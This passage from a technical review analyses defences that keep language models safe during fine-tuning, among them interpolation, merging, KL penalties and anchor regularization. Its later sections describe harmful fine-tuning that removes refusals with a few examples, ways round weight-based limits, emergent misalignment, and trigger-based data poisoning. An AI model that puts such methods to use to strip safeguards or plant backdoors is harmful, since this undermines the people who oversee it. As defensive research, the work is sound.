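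A rule that mixes in θ0 at every step would match the results better. With steps of constant size and direction, the model would settle (1 − η)/η steps away from θ0. That distance is 99 steps for η = 0.01, where the attack success rate was 10.2%, 3 steps for η = 0.25, where it was 2.7%, and 1.5 steps for η = 0.4, where it was 0%. Such a rule is a very strong start-point penalty in the form that Lubana and colleagues derived. It also has a problem, because a model held within three steps of its start could learn very little. The printed rule therefore does not support the claim that the average preserves safety by retaining θ0.

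The L2 penalty in the table lowered utility on both datasets and left safety almost as bad as before. This would fit the case in which safety and the task are sharp in the same directions, but it does not settle the matter either, because Kim and colleagues report only one result per dataset and do not give the penalty's strength.

Their other experiments fit a simpler explanation based on how far the weights moved. Attack success rates tended to be higher in models whose weights had moved further. On Dolly, LoRA, which restricts the change in weights, brought the AdvBench attack success rate to 3.7%, and limiting the size of gradients brought it to 9.6%. Gentler settings also had a drawback, since the model with the best training settings answered 75% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 80% for both the plain fine-tuned model and the moving average.

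### Changing only part of the model

A single α takes back the same share of every change, whether or not the change affected safety. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge only the layers that seem to have become unsafe. For each layer they take the difference between the aligned model's weights and those of its pretrained predecessor, which represents what alignment changed. They then measure how closely the fine-tuning update agrees in direction with its projection onto that difference. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold of about 0.7, they replace the update with a mixture,

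α × (task update) + (1 − α) × (safety update),

usually with α between 0.6 and 0.9. In the language of priors, this applies a strong pull to some layers and none to the rest.

The safety update comes from training the aligned model θ0 further on up to 2,500 harmful prompts with safe answers, so it pulls the fine-tuned weights toward a model safer than θ0. This helps explain why models gave fewer harmful answers after SafeMERGE than the original aligned models did, which would not be expected from a prior centred on θ0. Averaged over four models and two tasks, 12.2% of answers to the DirectHarm test prompts were harmful for the original models, 23.2% after plain fine-tuning and 8.9% after SafeMERGE. The average task score rose slightly, from 70.3 to 71.0.

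Merging every layer with the aligned model did worse than merging only selected layers, with 14.1% harmful answers and a task score of 67.0. Djuhera and colleagues present this as the method of Farn and colleagues, but their printed formula adds 0.5 times the aligned weights to the full fine-tuned weights. The coefficients sum to 1.5 rather than 1, so this is not interpolation. The two methods also move the weights toward different models, so the difference in results does not isolate the benefit of choosing layers.

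Raising the threshold merged more layers with the safety update, which made the models safer but worse at the task. Merging only eight layers removed much of the harm. These results support selective merging, although the team tuned most thresholds and mixing weights on the test sets. When they checked one model on separate data, the best threshold was nearly the same.

The method of choosing layers also mattered. Selecting them by how far their weights had moved reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 78.2% to 42.1%, and 17.4% of its answers were harmful. Selecting them by direction gave 78.5% accuracy and 8.8% harmful answers. Distance from θ0 is therefore a poor guide to which layers lost safety, even if it predicts damage to the model as a whole. Oddly, the merge based on distance also did much worse at mathematics than the aligned model, which scored 73.8%. The cause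 may be a loss barrier rather than a simple loss of task knowledge.

*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) introduces MergeAlign, which adds changes instead of averaging them. Its starting point is a pretrained model θ, from which one line of training produced an expert in medicine or finance, θ_d, and another produced an aligned assistant, θ_a. The merged model is

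θ + (θ_d − θ) + (θ_a − θ).

Both changes keep their full size, so there is no shrinkage. This should work if the changes hardly interfere with each other, which was apparently the case for medicine. On BeaverTails prompts, the share of safe answers rose from 67.8% for the medical expert to 99.7% for the merged model, while the average medical score stayed at 61.3. The results for finance were similar, and scaling either change down made the merged model worse. But merging a mathematics model reduced both its safety and its mathematical ability. The medical and finance experts had also never been through safety training, so MergeAlign introduced refusals rather than restoring lost ones.

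The narrowest repair is SPECTRA, from Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. It relies on a *refusal direction*, the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The method takes this direction r from the aligned model and changes the weights of a chosen layer in the fine-tuned model, so that the layer's output h becomes

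h + c(rᵀΠh)r.

Π keeps the part of the output that is most active on harmful prompts, and c sets the strength. A harmful prompt should produce a large push toward refusal, and a harmless prompt almost none. Finding r and Π requires harmful prompts but no further training.

On a Gemma model fine-tuned for finance, SPECTRA cut the attack success rate on harmful finance questions from 71.8% to 7.0%. On a Llama-2 finance model, SPECTRA cut the rate only from 8.5% to 7.1%, and it did not help against an attack that manipulates how the model generates text. The strength and the rank of Π had to be adjusted for each model.

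Chhabra and colleagues also found that, in a medical version of Llama-2, the chosen layer produced about a quarter less of the refusal signal than in the aligned model. Almost none of this reduction came from changes to that layer's own weights. Earlier layers had changed its inputs, a problem Peng and colleagues warned of when they argued that limiting each layer's weight change is not enough. SPECTRA therefore compensates for the damage in a later layer without undoing it.

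### Does safety change smoothly with α?

Farn and colleagues plotted task performance against attack success rate for all nine values of α and describe the curves as smooth. Djuhera and colleagues found that safety improved as they gave the safety update more weight. Kim and colleagues averaged their Dolly model equally with θ0 and report that safety improved while utility stayed fairly steady, but their wording is unclear on whether the attack success rate fell *to* 3% or *by* 3 points. None of these results suggests an abrupt change between the aligned and fine-tuned weights.

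Under the linear approximation, the log-odds of an unsafe answer should change not just smoothly but by equal amounts for equal increases in α. The MergeAlign experiments allow a rough check at two intermediate points, both SLERP merges of the aligned model and the medical expert. The two models' weights are probably close enough to parallel to treat the path between them as a straight line.

| Share of the medical expert | Unsafe answers, measured | Prediction from linear log-odds |
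|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | (endpoint) |
| 0.3 | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| 0.7 | 20.6% | 32.8% |
| 1 | 70.3% | (endpoint) |

The measured rate rises steadily, but it is flatter in the middle than predicted. This doesn't refute the assumption that logits change linearly along the line between the two models, because the prediction applies to each prompt separately. If some prompts switch from refusal to compliance early on the line and others late, their average is flatter than any single prompt's curve. The line also joins two models trained separately from a common ancestor, rather than an aligned model and its fine-tuned version. A proper test would follow individual prompts along the line.

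Safety changes more abruptly when the weights move in other directions. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the aligned model's weights, refusals had disappeared at a noise level of 0.004, while utility was declining only slowly. A smooth curve between θ0 and θ_ft therefore doesn't imply that safety will change smoothly under other weight changes of similar size.

### Refusing more and recognizing less

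An attack success rate can fall because a model has become better at identifying harm or just because it refuses more requests of every kind. Choudhary and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small aligned model. They trained one copy to refuse disguised harmful requests and another to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, then merged the copies with equal weights.

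| | Correct harm grades | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |

The averaged model kept nearly all of the refusals but could barely grade, scoring worse than random guessing among four levels. Three other merging methods did no better. All four merges would look successful if judged only by attack success rate.

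Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the size of the changes. Refusal training moved each layer four to five times as far as grading training, in a nearly perpendicular direction, so equal coefficients did not give the two models equal influence. But size cannot fully explain the imbalance under linear averaging. If each behaviour depended only on the change in its own direction, halving both changes would halve both effects, whatever their sizes. The behaviours probably compete, since a model that refuses a prompt cannot also grade it, and averaging logits favours the more confident answer.

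The refusal model also had about 29 times as much training data as the grading model. When the team cut its data to match, the linear average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly and refused 58.8% of harmful requests. A method that randomly drops many of the weight changes before merging shifted the model toward grading, with 20.0% correct grades and 29.2% refusals. The size of the changes affects the outcome, but equalizing the data did not produce a model that could do both tasks. Rescaling the two changes to the same length before merging would be a better test.

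Repair methods can also cause over-refusal. Chhabra and colleagues gave repaired models 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions and counted wrongful refusals. SafeMERGE raised the refusal rate by 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model, while SPECTRA raised it by at most 1.3. Djuhera and colleagues had reported that SafeMERGE caused almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following, but those tests were not designed to detect wrongful refusals. Some of SafeMERGE's lower harm score may therefore come from indiscriminate refusal. Farn and colleagues did not measure wrongful refusals, so it is unknown whether the same is true of plain interpolation.

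### Comparing safety at equal capability

A model can easily stay safe through fine-tuning if it learns nothing. In Farn and colleagues' experiments, dropout gave Qwen a lower HEx-PHI rate on the medical task than interpolation did (7.7% against 11.1%), but the task score with dropout (0.523) was below the aligned model's (0.527), so the lower rate should not count as a success for dropout.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose that researchers set a capability target and compare safety only among models that reach it. They fine-tuned four models on five datasets with four LoRA settings each, and measured accuracy and safety after each of five passes over the data. Accuracy was generally highest at the end of training, so users would most likely choose the final versions. Harmfulness often peaked early and then fell, so a study that stops after one or two passes may overstate the loss of safety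 in the model people would use.

Their results also depended on the judge. A classifier for harmful content and a classifier for compliance led to different conclusions about the same models trained on Alpaca.

Kim and colleagues' main measure has different weaknesses. It counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "illegal", "As an" and even "Hello!". Detailed instructions for a crime would count as safe if they mentioned that it was illegal, while gibberish without a listed phrase would count as a successful attack. GPT-4o also rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and its ratings put the main methods in the same order. For Dolly, the mean rating was 1.59 after plain fine-tuning, 1.34 with the best settings and 1.02 with the moving average.

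The best evidence for interpolation at equal capability comes from LLaMA's medical task. Weight decay, dropout and interpolation all reached a task score of about 0.574, but their HEx-PHI rates were 32.2%, 31.4% and 4.1% respectively, so interpolation preserved far more safety. This result comes from one model of 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on harmless data, and the weight decay penalty was very weak.

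## Experiments that penalize departure from the aligned model during training

The weight decay in Farn and colleagues' comparison was too weak to act as a real prior, and Hao and colleagues tested their start-point penalty without any harmful requests. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty strong enough to change behaviour. It studies *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly far outside that subject. For instance, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

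### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

The team fine-tuned two aligned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on four datasets: code with hidden vulnerabilities, and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each run used LoRA and made one pass over 5,400 examples. GPT-4o-mini graded the models' answers to 24 general questions for alignment and coherence, each on a scale from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

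They also asked each model held-out questions from the training subject to see whether it had learned the bad advice itself. They think a good method should allow this "in-domain" misalignment, because a method that prevents it may simply be preventing learning.

The KL penalty changes the training loss to

L(θ) + λ D_KL(θ, θ0),

where D_KL is the KL divergence from the aligned model and λ is 0.1 in the main runs. A second penalty uses the squared distance between the two models' internal activations at every fifth layer. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to supply it themselves, and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting does something similar with an instruction telling the model that it is malicious. Finally, interleaving mixes ordinary instruction data into the training set.

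The table gives results for the 7B model in percent. The last three columns are averages over the four datasets.

| | Legal: general misalignment | Medical: general misalignment | General misalignment | In-domain misalignment | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 25.29 | 19.75 | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 2.21 | 1.58 | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Penalty on activations | 26.75 | 20.21 | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
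| Preventive steering | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.46 | 9.75 | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Interleaving, random 5% | 2.33 | 4.42 | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Interleaving, selected 5% | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the general misalignment and nearly all of the incoherence, but it also halved what the model learned in domain. On the 32B model, it cut general misalignment from 40.8% to 5.8% for legal advice and from 35.4% to 2.5% for medical advice. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Kaczér and colleagues report 2.21% for the legal KL setting in one place and 2.96% in another.

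The penalty on activations had almost no effect, but it was probably too weak to be a fair test. Raising its strength from 0.01 to 1 changed neither general nor in-domain misalignment. A penalty that restrained the model should at least have made it learn the bad advice more slowly.

### A penalty measured on the task's own prompts

The KL term is computed only on the training examples. When the training data is medical, the term compares the two models on medical questions, but not on harmful requests or the general questions that reveal emergent misalignment. In the Bayesian reading of KL training, the prior applies directly to medical answers and affects refusals only through the shared weights.

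For a small weight change u, the KL penalty is about (λ/2)uᵀFu, where F is the Fisher information on the training prompts. Fisher information often approximates the curvature of the task loss, so the penalty has roughly the form that is equivalent to weight interpolation. The earlier algebra therefore suggests that its indirect effect should be to shrink the weight change by a similar proportion in every direction that the task moves the weights, whether or not that direction matters for safety.

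The medical results seem to contradict this, since the penalty removed 92% of the general misalignment but only 31% of the in-domain misalignment. But the penalty looks less selective in log-odds than in percentages, because the same shift in log-odds reduces a small probability by a larger proportion than one near 50%. In log-odds, the penalized medical model kept about 52% of the general shift that plain fine-tuning produced and 89% of the in-domain shift. For security advice the figures were 53% and 55%, close to what interpolation would give. These estimates are rough, because they pool different questions and the original model's general misalignment rate of 0.08% rests on very few answers.

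The penalty had to be strong enough to prevent general misalignment but weak enough to allow in-domain learning. On medical advice, λ = 0.03 preserved in-domain learning but left half of the general misalignment (10.3%). At λ = 0.3, general misalignment disappeared, but the model learned less of the training task, and in-domain misalignment fell to 6.6%. Kaczér and colleagues chose 0.1 after comparing both measures, which a user without a safety test could not do.

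### Does a strong prior block distant tasks?

Shrinkage theory predicts that a prior strong enough to resist harmful data will also prevent a model from learning harmless tasks that lie far from it. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic in which the symbols change their meanings, so that + might stand for multiplication. With plain fine-tuning, the model reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of the altered arithmetic. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at its pre-training level of 0 to 1%. None of the other interventions stopped the model from learning the task.

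When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the KL penalty improved the results. The model scored 40.8% before fine-tuning, 37.0% after plain fine-tuning, and 48.2% after fine-tuning with the penalty. This is consistent with the idea that a prior should help when the right answer is already close to it, but this result also comes from a single run.

The second harmless task was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from 0% to 41.6% with plain fine-tuning and to 44.6% with the KL penalty. Five repeated runs of plain fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the penalty did not reduce accuracy on this task.

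Both tasks started near 0%, so the starting score is a poor measure of distance from the prior. That distance depends on the probability the aligned model assigns to the right answer. In altered arithmetic, the model assigns a high probability to a different number. In the Faroese task, the answer is a phrase copied from a passage in the prompt, and the model may already have assigned that phrase a fairly high probability even though its own answers never matched it exactly. If so, a task can be unfamiliar without being far from the prior.

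The complete failure on altered arithmetic is still surprising for λ = 0.1. Suppose the aligned model gives the correct token (the fragment of text that a model writes at each step) a probability of 0.01%. If the loss and the penalty count tokens in the same way, the best compromise raises that probability to about 89%. Either training ended long before reaching that compromise, or the penalty was effectively much stronger than its coefficient suggests, perhaps because the code summed it over tokens but averaged the loss. The arithmetic results cover only this strength, so a weaker penalty might have let the model learn.

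A smaller experiment with reinforcement learning did vary the strength of the penalty. Training on school mathematics raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-weight model from 66% to 91%. With KL penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, the trained model reached 88%, 78% and 61%. The theory predicts this fall in accuracy as the prior grows stronger.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, found a better compromise by changing the penalty over time. In subliminal learning, a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through data that do not mention it. Here, a teacher told to favour a particular animal wrote solutions to mathematics problems. The team removed every solution that mentioned the animal, but students trained on the rest often came to favour it too. Their method, *liminal training*, applies a KL penalty toward the starting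 model at full strength for the first of three passes over the data, then fades it to zero.

Across five models, ordinary training raised the probability of naming the animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.9. Average gains in mathematics were almost the same (23.0 and 22.2 points), although Llama-3-8B gained 7 points less with the penalty. Penalties concentrated late in training worked worse than a constant penalty.

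A fixed prior cannot explain this difference in timing. Once the penalty has faded to zero, the loss contains no prior, and in a quadratic problem trained to convergence the early penalty would not affect the final weights. The benefit must therefore depend on the path training takes and where it stops. These traits were mostly harmless preferences, so the same schedule may or may not protect refusals.

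### Safety as extra training examples

The g-prior is equivalent to adding imaginary examples that use only the task's own prompts. Interleaving adds real examples whose prompts can come from anywhere, so a provider can place the prior's weight on behaviour that the task data do not cover.

Kaczér and colleagues drew their examples from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a general collection of instructions and answers. Adding 5%, or about 270 examples, reduced the 7B model's general misalignment from 25.3% to 2.3% for legal advice and from 19.8% to 4.4% for medical advice. In-domain misalignment hardly changed. This is consistent with interleaving acting as a prior. The 270 examples cannot outweigh 5,400 task examples on the task's own subject, but they can determine how the model answers general questions, where the task data provide no direct evidence.

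In one variant, the aligned model wrote the answers itself, which is closest to the g-prior's imaginary examples. At 5%, general misalignment was 2.5% for legal advice and 4.5% for medical advice, about the same as with the ready-made answers.

Choosing the examples helped more. The team scored each candidate by

(misaligned models' loss − aligned model's loss) / (aligned model's loss + ε),

where each loss is an average per token and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. A high score marks an answer that the aligned model finds natural and misaligned models find unlikely. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the fine-tuned models less coherent, so the team removed them. The remaining examples cut general misalignment by 94% on average without reducing in-domain learning. To find them, the team needed misaligned models for comparison,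 but these came from the other three datasets and not from the one under test.

The amount of data also mattered. After legal training, general misalignment was 12.6% with 1% selected data and 0.8% with 5%. The 32B model needed more, with general misalignment after medical training at 7.9% with 5% and 0.4% with 50%. At 20%, random data also raised the share of incoherent answers after legal training from 22.7% to 33.4%. Incoherent answers cannot count as misaligned, so they may account for part of the apparent improvement.

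Interleaving leaves the bad examples at full weight. The Bayesian Data Scheduler, from *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, tries to discount them. It gives each of the user's examples a hidden variable w_i and infers these variables together with the model's weights. The training loss is

Σ ℓ_j(θ) over the safety examples + Σ s_i ℓ_i(θ) over the user's examples,

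where ℓ is the loss on one example and s_i = exp(w_i)/Σ exp(w_k), so the user's examples share a total weight of 1. Leaving aside the prior on w and a constant factor, each update moves w_i by

−s_i(ℓ_i − Σ s_k ℓ_k).

An example's weight rises if its loss is below the weighted average and falls if its loss is above it. If two equally weighted examples have losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, so the first example's weight rises and the second's falls. Harmful examples tend to have higher losses because the model is also learning from the safety data. Adding random noise to every update makes the final values approximate a sample from the joint posterior.

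The data weights must share a total because otherwise every positive loss would push its own weight down, and the method would discard the useful data along with the harmful data.

The experiments measured a *harmful score*, the share of answers to harmful requests that an automatic classifier flags as unsafe. For Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on a sentiment-classification task with 0 to 20% harmful examples, the harmful score averaged 33.6% with plain fine-tuning and 1.3% with the scheduler. Task accuracy was also higher with the scheduler, at 93.8% compared with 90.4%. With 90% harmful examples, the scheduler's harmful score was still only 1.5%.

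This resembles the heavy-tailed model of the data discussed earlier, which can reject a few contrary examples as outliers. It has a corresponding weakness, because the update treats a high-loss example the same way whether it conflicts with safety or is just unfamiliar. Altered arithmetic would be a good test, since its correct answers are as improbable under the aligned model as harmful ones might be.

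### Penalties on weights, and ways around them

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to limit the movement of the weights themselves. It alternated between training on safety data and training on the user's data. Each phase added a *proximal term*, (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_prev‖², where θ_prev is the model at the end of the previous phase. This term is a start-point penalty whose centre is updated after each phase.

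On sentiment classification with up to 30% harmful examples, the average harmful score was 48.3% after plain fine-tuning and 39.6% with Lisa, while accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.8%. The proximal term alone, without safety data, lowered the harmful score to 32.5%, but accuracy fell to 87.0%. A model trained only on safety data had a harmful score of about 34%, so the penalty alone prevented essentially all of the increase from fine-tuning.

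Huang and colleagues also tried a penalty weighted by Fisher information. In theory, this is a good choice if the weighting reflects safety, but accuracy dropped to 18%. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the penalty probably kept the model from even adopting the required answer format. A result from one badly set penalty strength is weak evidence about whether the weighting is useful.

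AsFT takes the shape of its penalty from the models' weights and needs no safety data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, start from the same difference that SafeMERGE uses, between the aligned model's weights and the base model's, and call it the alignment direction, d. If ΔW is the change during fine-tuning, the loss is

L(θ) + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖²,

where C⊥ removes the part of the change that lies along d. As a prior, this is flat along the alignment direction and narrow everywhere else.

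When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on news classification with 0 to 20% harmful data, AsFT lowered the average harmful score from 21.5% to 4.1% and left accuracy unchanged at about 83.5%. In an earlier and fuller version of *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that penalty strengths between 0.1 and 10 all worked, which would make the width of the prior much easier to choose. They also found that Llama-2's weights could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along a harmful one before safety failed, and Gemma-2-9B's could move 67 times as far.

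The harmful updates were almost perpendicular to d, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. The similarity would be close to −1 if harmful fine-tuning reversed safety training. Harmful fine-tuning therefore removes the model's refusals without undoing the weight changes that produced them, and a prior that penalizes only movement back toward the base model would barely penalize it.

It is less clear that AsFT's results come from the directional form of its penalty. Nearly every direction in a large weight matrix is perpendicular to d, so the penalty covers almost all possible movement, much as an ordinary start-point penalty does. To save computation, AsFT also replaces the exact projection onto d with ddᵀ/‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the Frobenius norm. The eigenvalues of an exact projection are all 0 or 1, whereas those of the substitute add up to ‖d‖. Safety training changed about 700 effective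 directions per matrix, so the substitute's eigenvalues would average near 1 over those directions only if ‖d‖ were around 700. If ‖d‖ is much smaller, the substitute exempts very little of ΔW from the penalty, and AsFT is nearly the same as penalizing ‖ΔW‖².

The AsFT ablation compares the method with a penalty only on movement *along* d. That penalty did not help, as expected, since harmful updates hardly move in that direction. Comparing AsFT with an equally strong penalty on all movement from the starting weights would show whether its benefit depends on the choice of direction.

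In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) doubt that limits on weights can work at all. They argue that a large network has so many redundant weights that training can usually produce the same harmful behaviour by another route, within whatever limit the defender sets. In one test, the harmful score climbed from 8% to 73% while the distance from the aligned weights stayed near 0.9. Harmless tasks typically moved the weights farther, by more than 2. A limit on internal activations failed in a similar way.

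This is a serious problem for a prior of equal width in every direction, because any width that lets the model learn the harmless tasks also lets it reach the harmful solution. In work on emergent misalignment, Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change in weights than becoming misaligned only within one subject, so a penalty on distance may even favour general misalignment. The objection is weaker against a penalty whose shape reflects safety, since it could penalize the harmful change heavily even though that change is small.

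### Holding the first words in place

Another option is to constrain the outputs that determine whether a model refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Much of what looks like safe behaviour results from starting with a refusal. The output probabilities of aligned and base models also differ most over the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

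Their training loss for the token y_t at position t is

−(2/β_t) log σ(β_t log[π_θ(y_t)/π_0(y_t)]),

where π_θ and π_0 are the probabilities under the current and aligned models given the preceding text, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

2σ(β_t log[π_0(y_t)/π_θ(y_t)]).

This factor is 1 at the start of training and shrinks as the target token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model. Once the token is ten times as probable, the factor is 0.89 for β = 0.1 but only 0.02 for β = 2. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

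The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The constrained loss kept the ASR low in every case.

| Fine-tuning data | ASR, plain | ASR, constrained | Task score, plain | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | | |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

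The aligned model scored 25.5 on mathematics before fine-tuning, so the constraint reduced the gain by about a quarter. For a Gemma model, the constraint did not reduce the gain (63.3 and 63.6).

Qi and colleagues derive their loss from KL-regularized reinforcement learning, but on any single target answer it only slows the change in a token's probability and never pulls it back toward its old value. This is because the factor that scales the token's gradient shrinks but never turns negative. Long training should therefore gradually overcome the constraint. The results of Lu and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for 20 passes over data with 10% harmful examples, and the average harmful score over four tasks was 70.7% for plain fine-tuning and 25.1% for the token-wise constraint. They also used a different model and judge from Qi and colleagues, so longer training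 may not fully explain the constraint's weaker protection.

A recent related method, *Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026), penalizes the squared change in the scores of only a few tokens, such as "I" and "cannot", at every position in the training text. After LoRA training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 23.7% of test requests without the penalty, and to 2.9% when the penalty covered "I" alone. This is impressive for such a small constraint, but somewhat puzzling, because the probability of "I" also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, which remain free to rise. The penalty may therefore work partly by restraining the weights in general. Bach and Tran also used stronger penalties for riskier datasets, so a provider would have to know in advance which datasets are risky.

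All of these token penalties still measure change on the user's own training text. The remedy that Lu and colleagues propose, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, measures it on harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, they record the aligned model's final internal state h for a few such requests, called anchors. During training they minimize

L(θ) + λ × the average of ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ0(x)‖² over the anchors x.

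The model scores each possible next token by multiplying h by a fixed vector for that token. The rest of the network affects these scores only through h, so if h stays the same at the end of a request, the probabilities for the first token of the answer also stay the same, however much the weights have changed. The method does not constrain later tokens, so it apparently relies on the pattern Qi and colleagues described, in which an answer that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

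With eight anchors, the average harmful score was 5.7%, compared with 52.5% for Lisa under the same conditions. Average task performance was 78.2%, about the same as with plain fine-tuning (78.1%). Even one anchor kept the harmful score below 10%.

According to the conference listing's summary of *Safety Anchor*, the model remains safe "no matter how its internal settings are altered". The mathematics supports this only for the anchors, and only to the extent that training holds h in place. For any other request, safety depends on the network treating it like an anchor. The redundancy that makes limits on weights ineffective could in principle let a model refuse the anchors but answer other harmful requests. The 1,000 test requests were new to the model, but they came from the same collection as the anchors and the harmful training examples. Testing on very different requests would show how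 widely the protection from a handful of anchors extends.

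## Fine-tuning on harmful data: how many examples overturn safety

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo most of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested this model, which users could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. They trained each model for five passes over 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The ten-example run took only five weight updates for Llama and cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5. *Shadow Alignment* reports a similar result for openly released models after one GPU hour of training on 100 malicious examples.

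Qi and colleagues tested the models on 330 new harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the share of answers rated 5 and the prior weight, in examples, that the toy model of refusal would need to produce that share.

| | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful answers | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
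| GPT-3.5 Turbo, implied prior weight | | 3 | 18 | 25 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful answers | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, implied prior weight | | 10 | 24 | 49 |

All of these weights are small, but no single weight fits either Llama or GPT-3.5. This is partly because enough harmful data pushes compliance to 98% in the toy model, whereas Llama levelled off at 80% and GPT-3.5 at around 90%. Some of the remaining answers may have been unhelpful rather than safe. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) fine-tunes models on 25 to 100 harmful examples. Its test for refusals and its classifier for harmful content disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers, so differences of a few percentage points between runs mean little.

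### Why the implied strength depends on the training run

These runs had no penalty toward the aligned model, so the only thing holding the weights back was that training stopped. The quadratic picture shows how strong a prior that amounts to. Suppose a dataset of N examples contains m harmful ones, and only these affect the loss along the direction that controls refusal, where each has curvature h. With step size η and batches of B examples, E passes over the data take NE/B steps, and each step closes a share ηhm/N of the remaining distance. By the end, training has covered about

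1 − exp(−m/n0) of the distance, with n0 = B/(ηhE).

The number n0 acts as the prior weight. If m, the number of harmful examples, is much smaller than n0, refusal hardly changes. If m is much larger, the harmful data mostly determine the model's behavior. For Llama, fitting a curve that rises from the measured 0.3% to a ceiling of 80% gives an n0 of about 6 and correctly predicts no further rise between 50 and 100 examples. This is weak support because the curve uses two fitted numbers to match three data points.

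The dataset size N cancels out, so the number of harmful examples matters but their share of the dataset does not. This assumes that the number of passes over the data is fixed, rather than the number of steps.

The prior weight also falls as the learning rate or the number of passes rises. In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on ten examples that contained nothing harmful but gave the model a new, completely obedient persona. The rate of harmful answers under that persona was 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. The toy model would need prior weights of 45, 10 and 3.5 to match these rates, even though the aligned model and the data didn't change. With 100 openly harmful examples, the number of passes made little difference, as the formula predicts once m is far above n0.

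Training settings can affect the outcome of harmful fine-tuning more than any plausible difference between models. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained model of 1.5 billion weights on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. With the standard settings, the average attack success rate over three tests was 51%. Changing only the optimizer or the learning rate produced averages from 7% to 80%. An estimate of how many harmful examples overturn a model's safety is therefore incomplete without the training settings.

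The size of the safety training set does not appear in n0. Llama and GPT-3.5 had learned to refuse from thousands of examples or more, but plain fine-tuning uses that training only to set the centre of the prior, not its width. This is why ten examples can outweigh thousands. The results therefore measure the strength of the fine-tuning run more than the strength of the aligned model's safety.

### Count or share

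The best test of whether the number of harmful examples matters more than their share of the data comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips bad examples into training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples and varied the number of harmful ones. Each harmful request contained a trigger, a fixed phrase meant to switch on the bad behaviour. For each of these, the data also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The team trained for one pass over the data and ran each setting five times.

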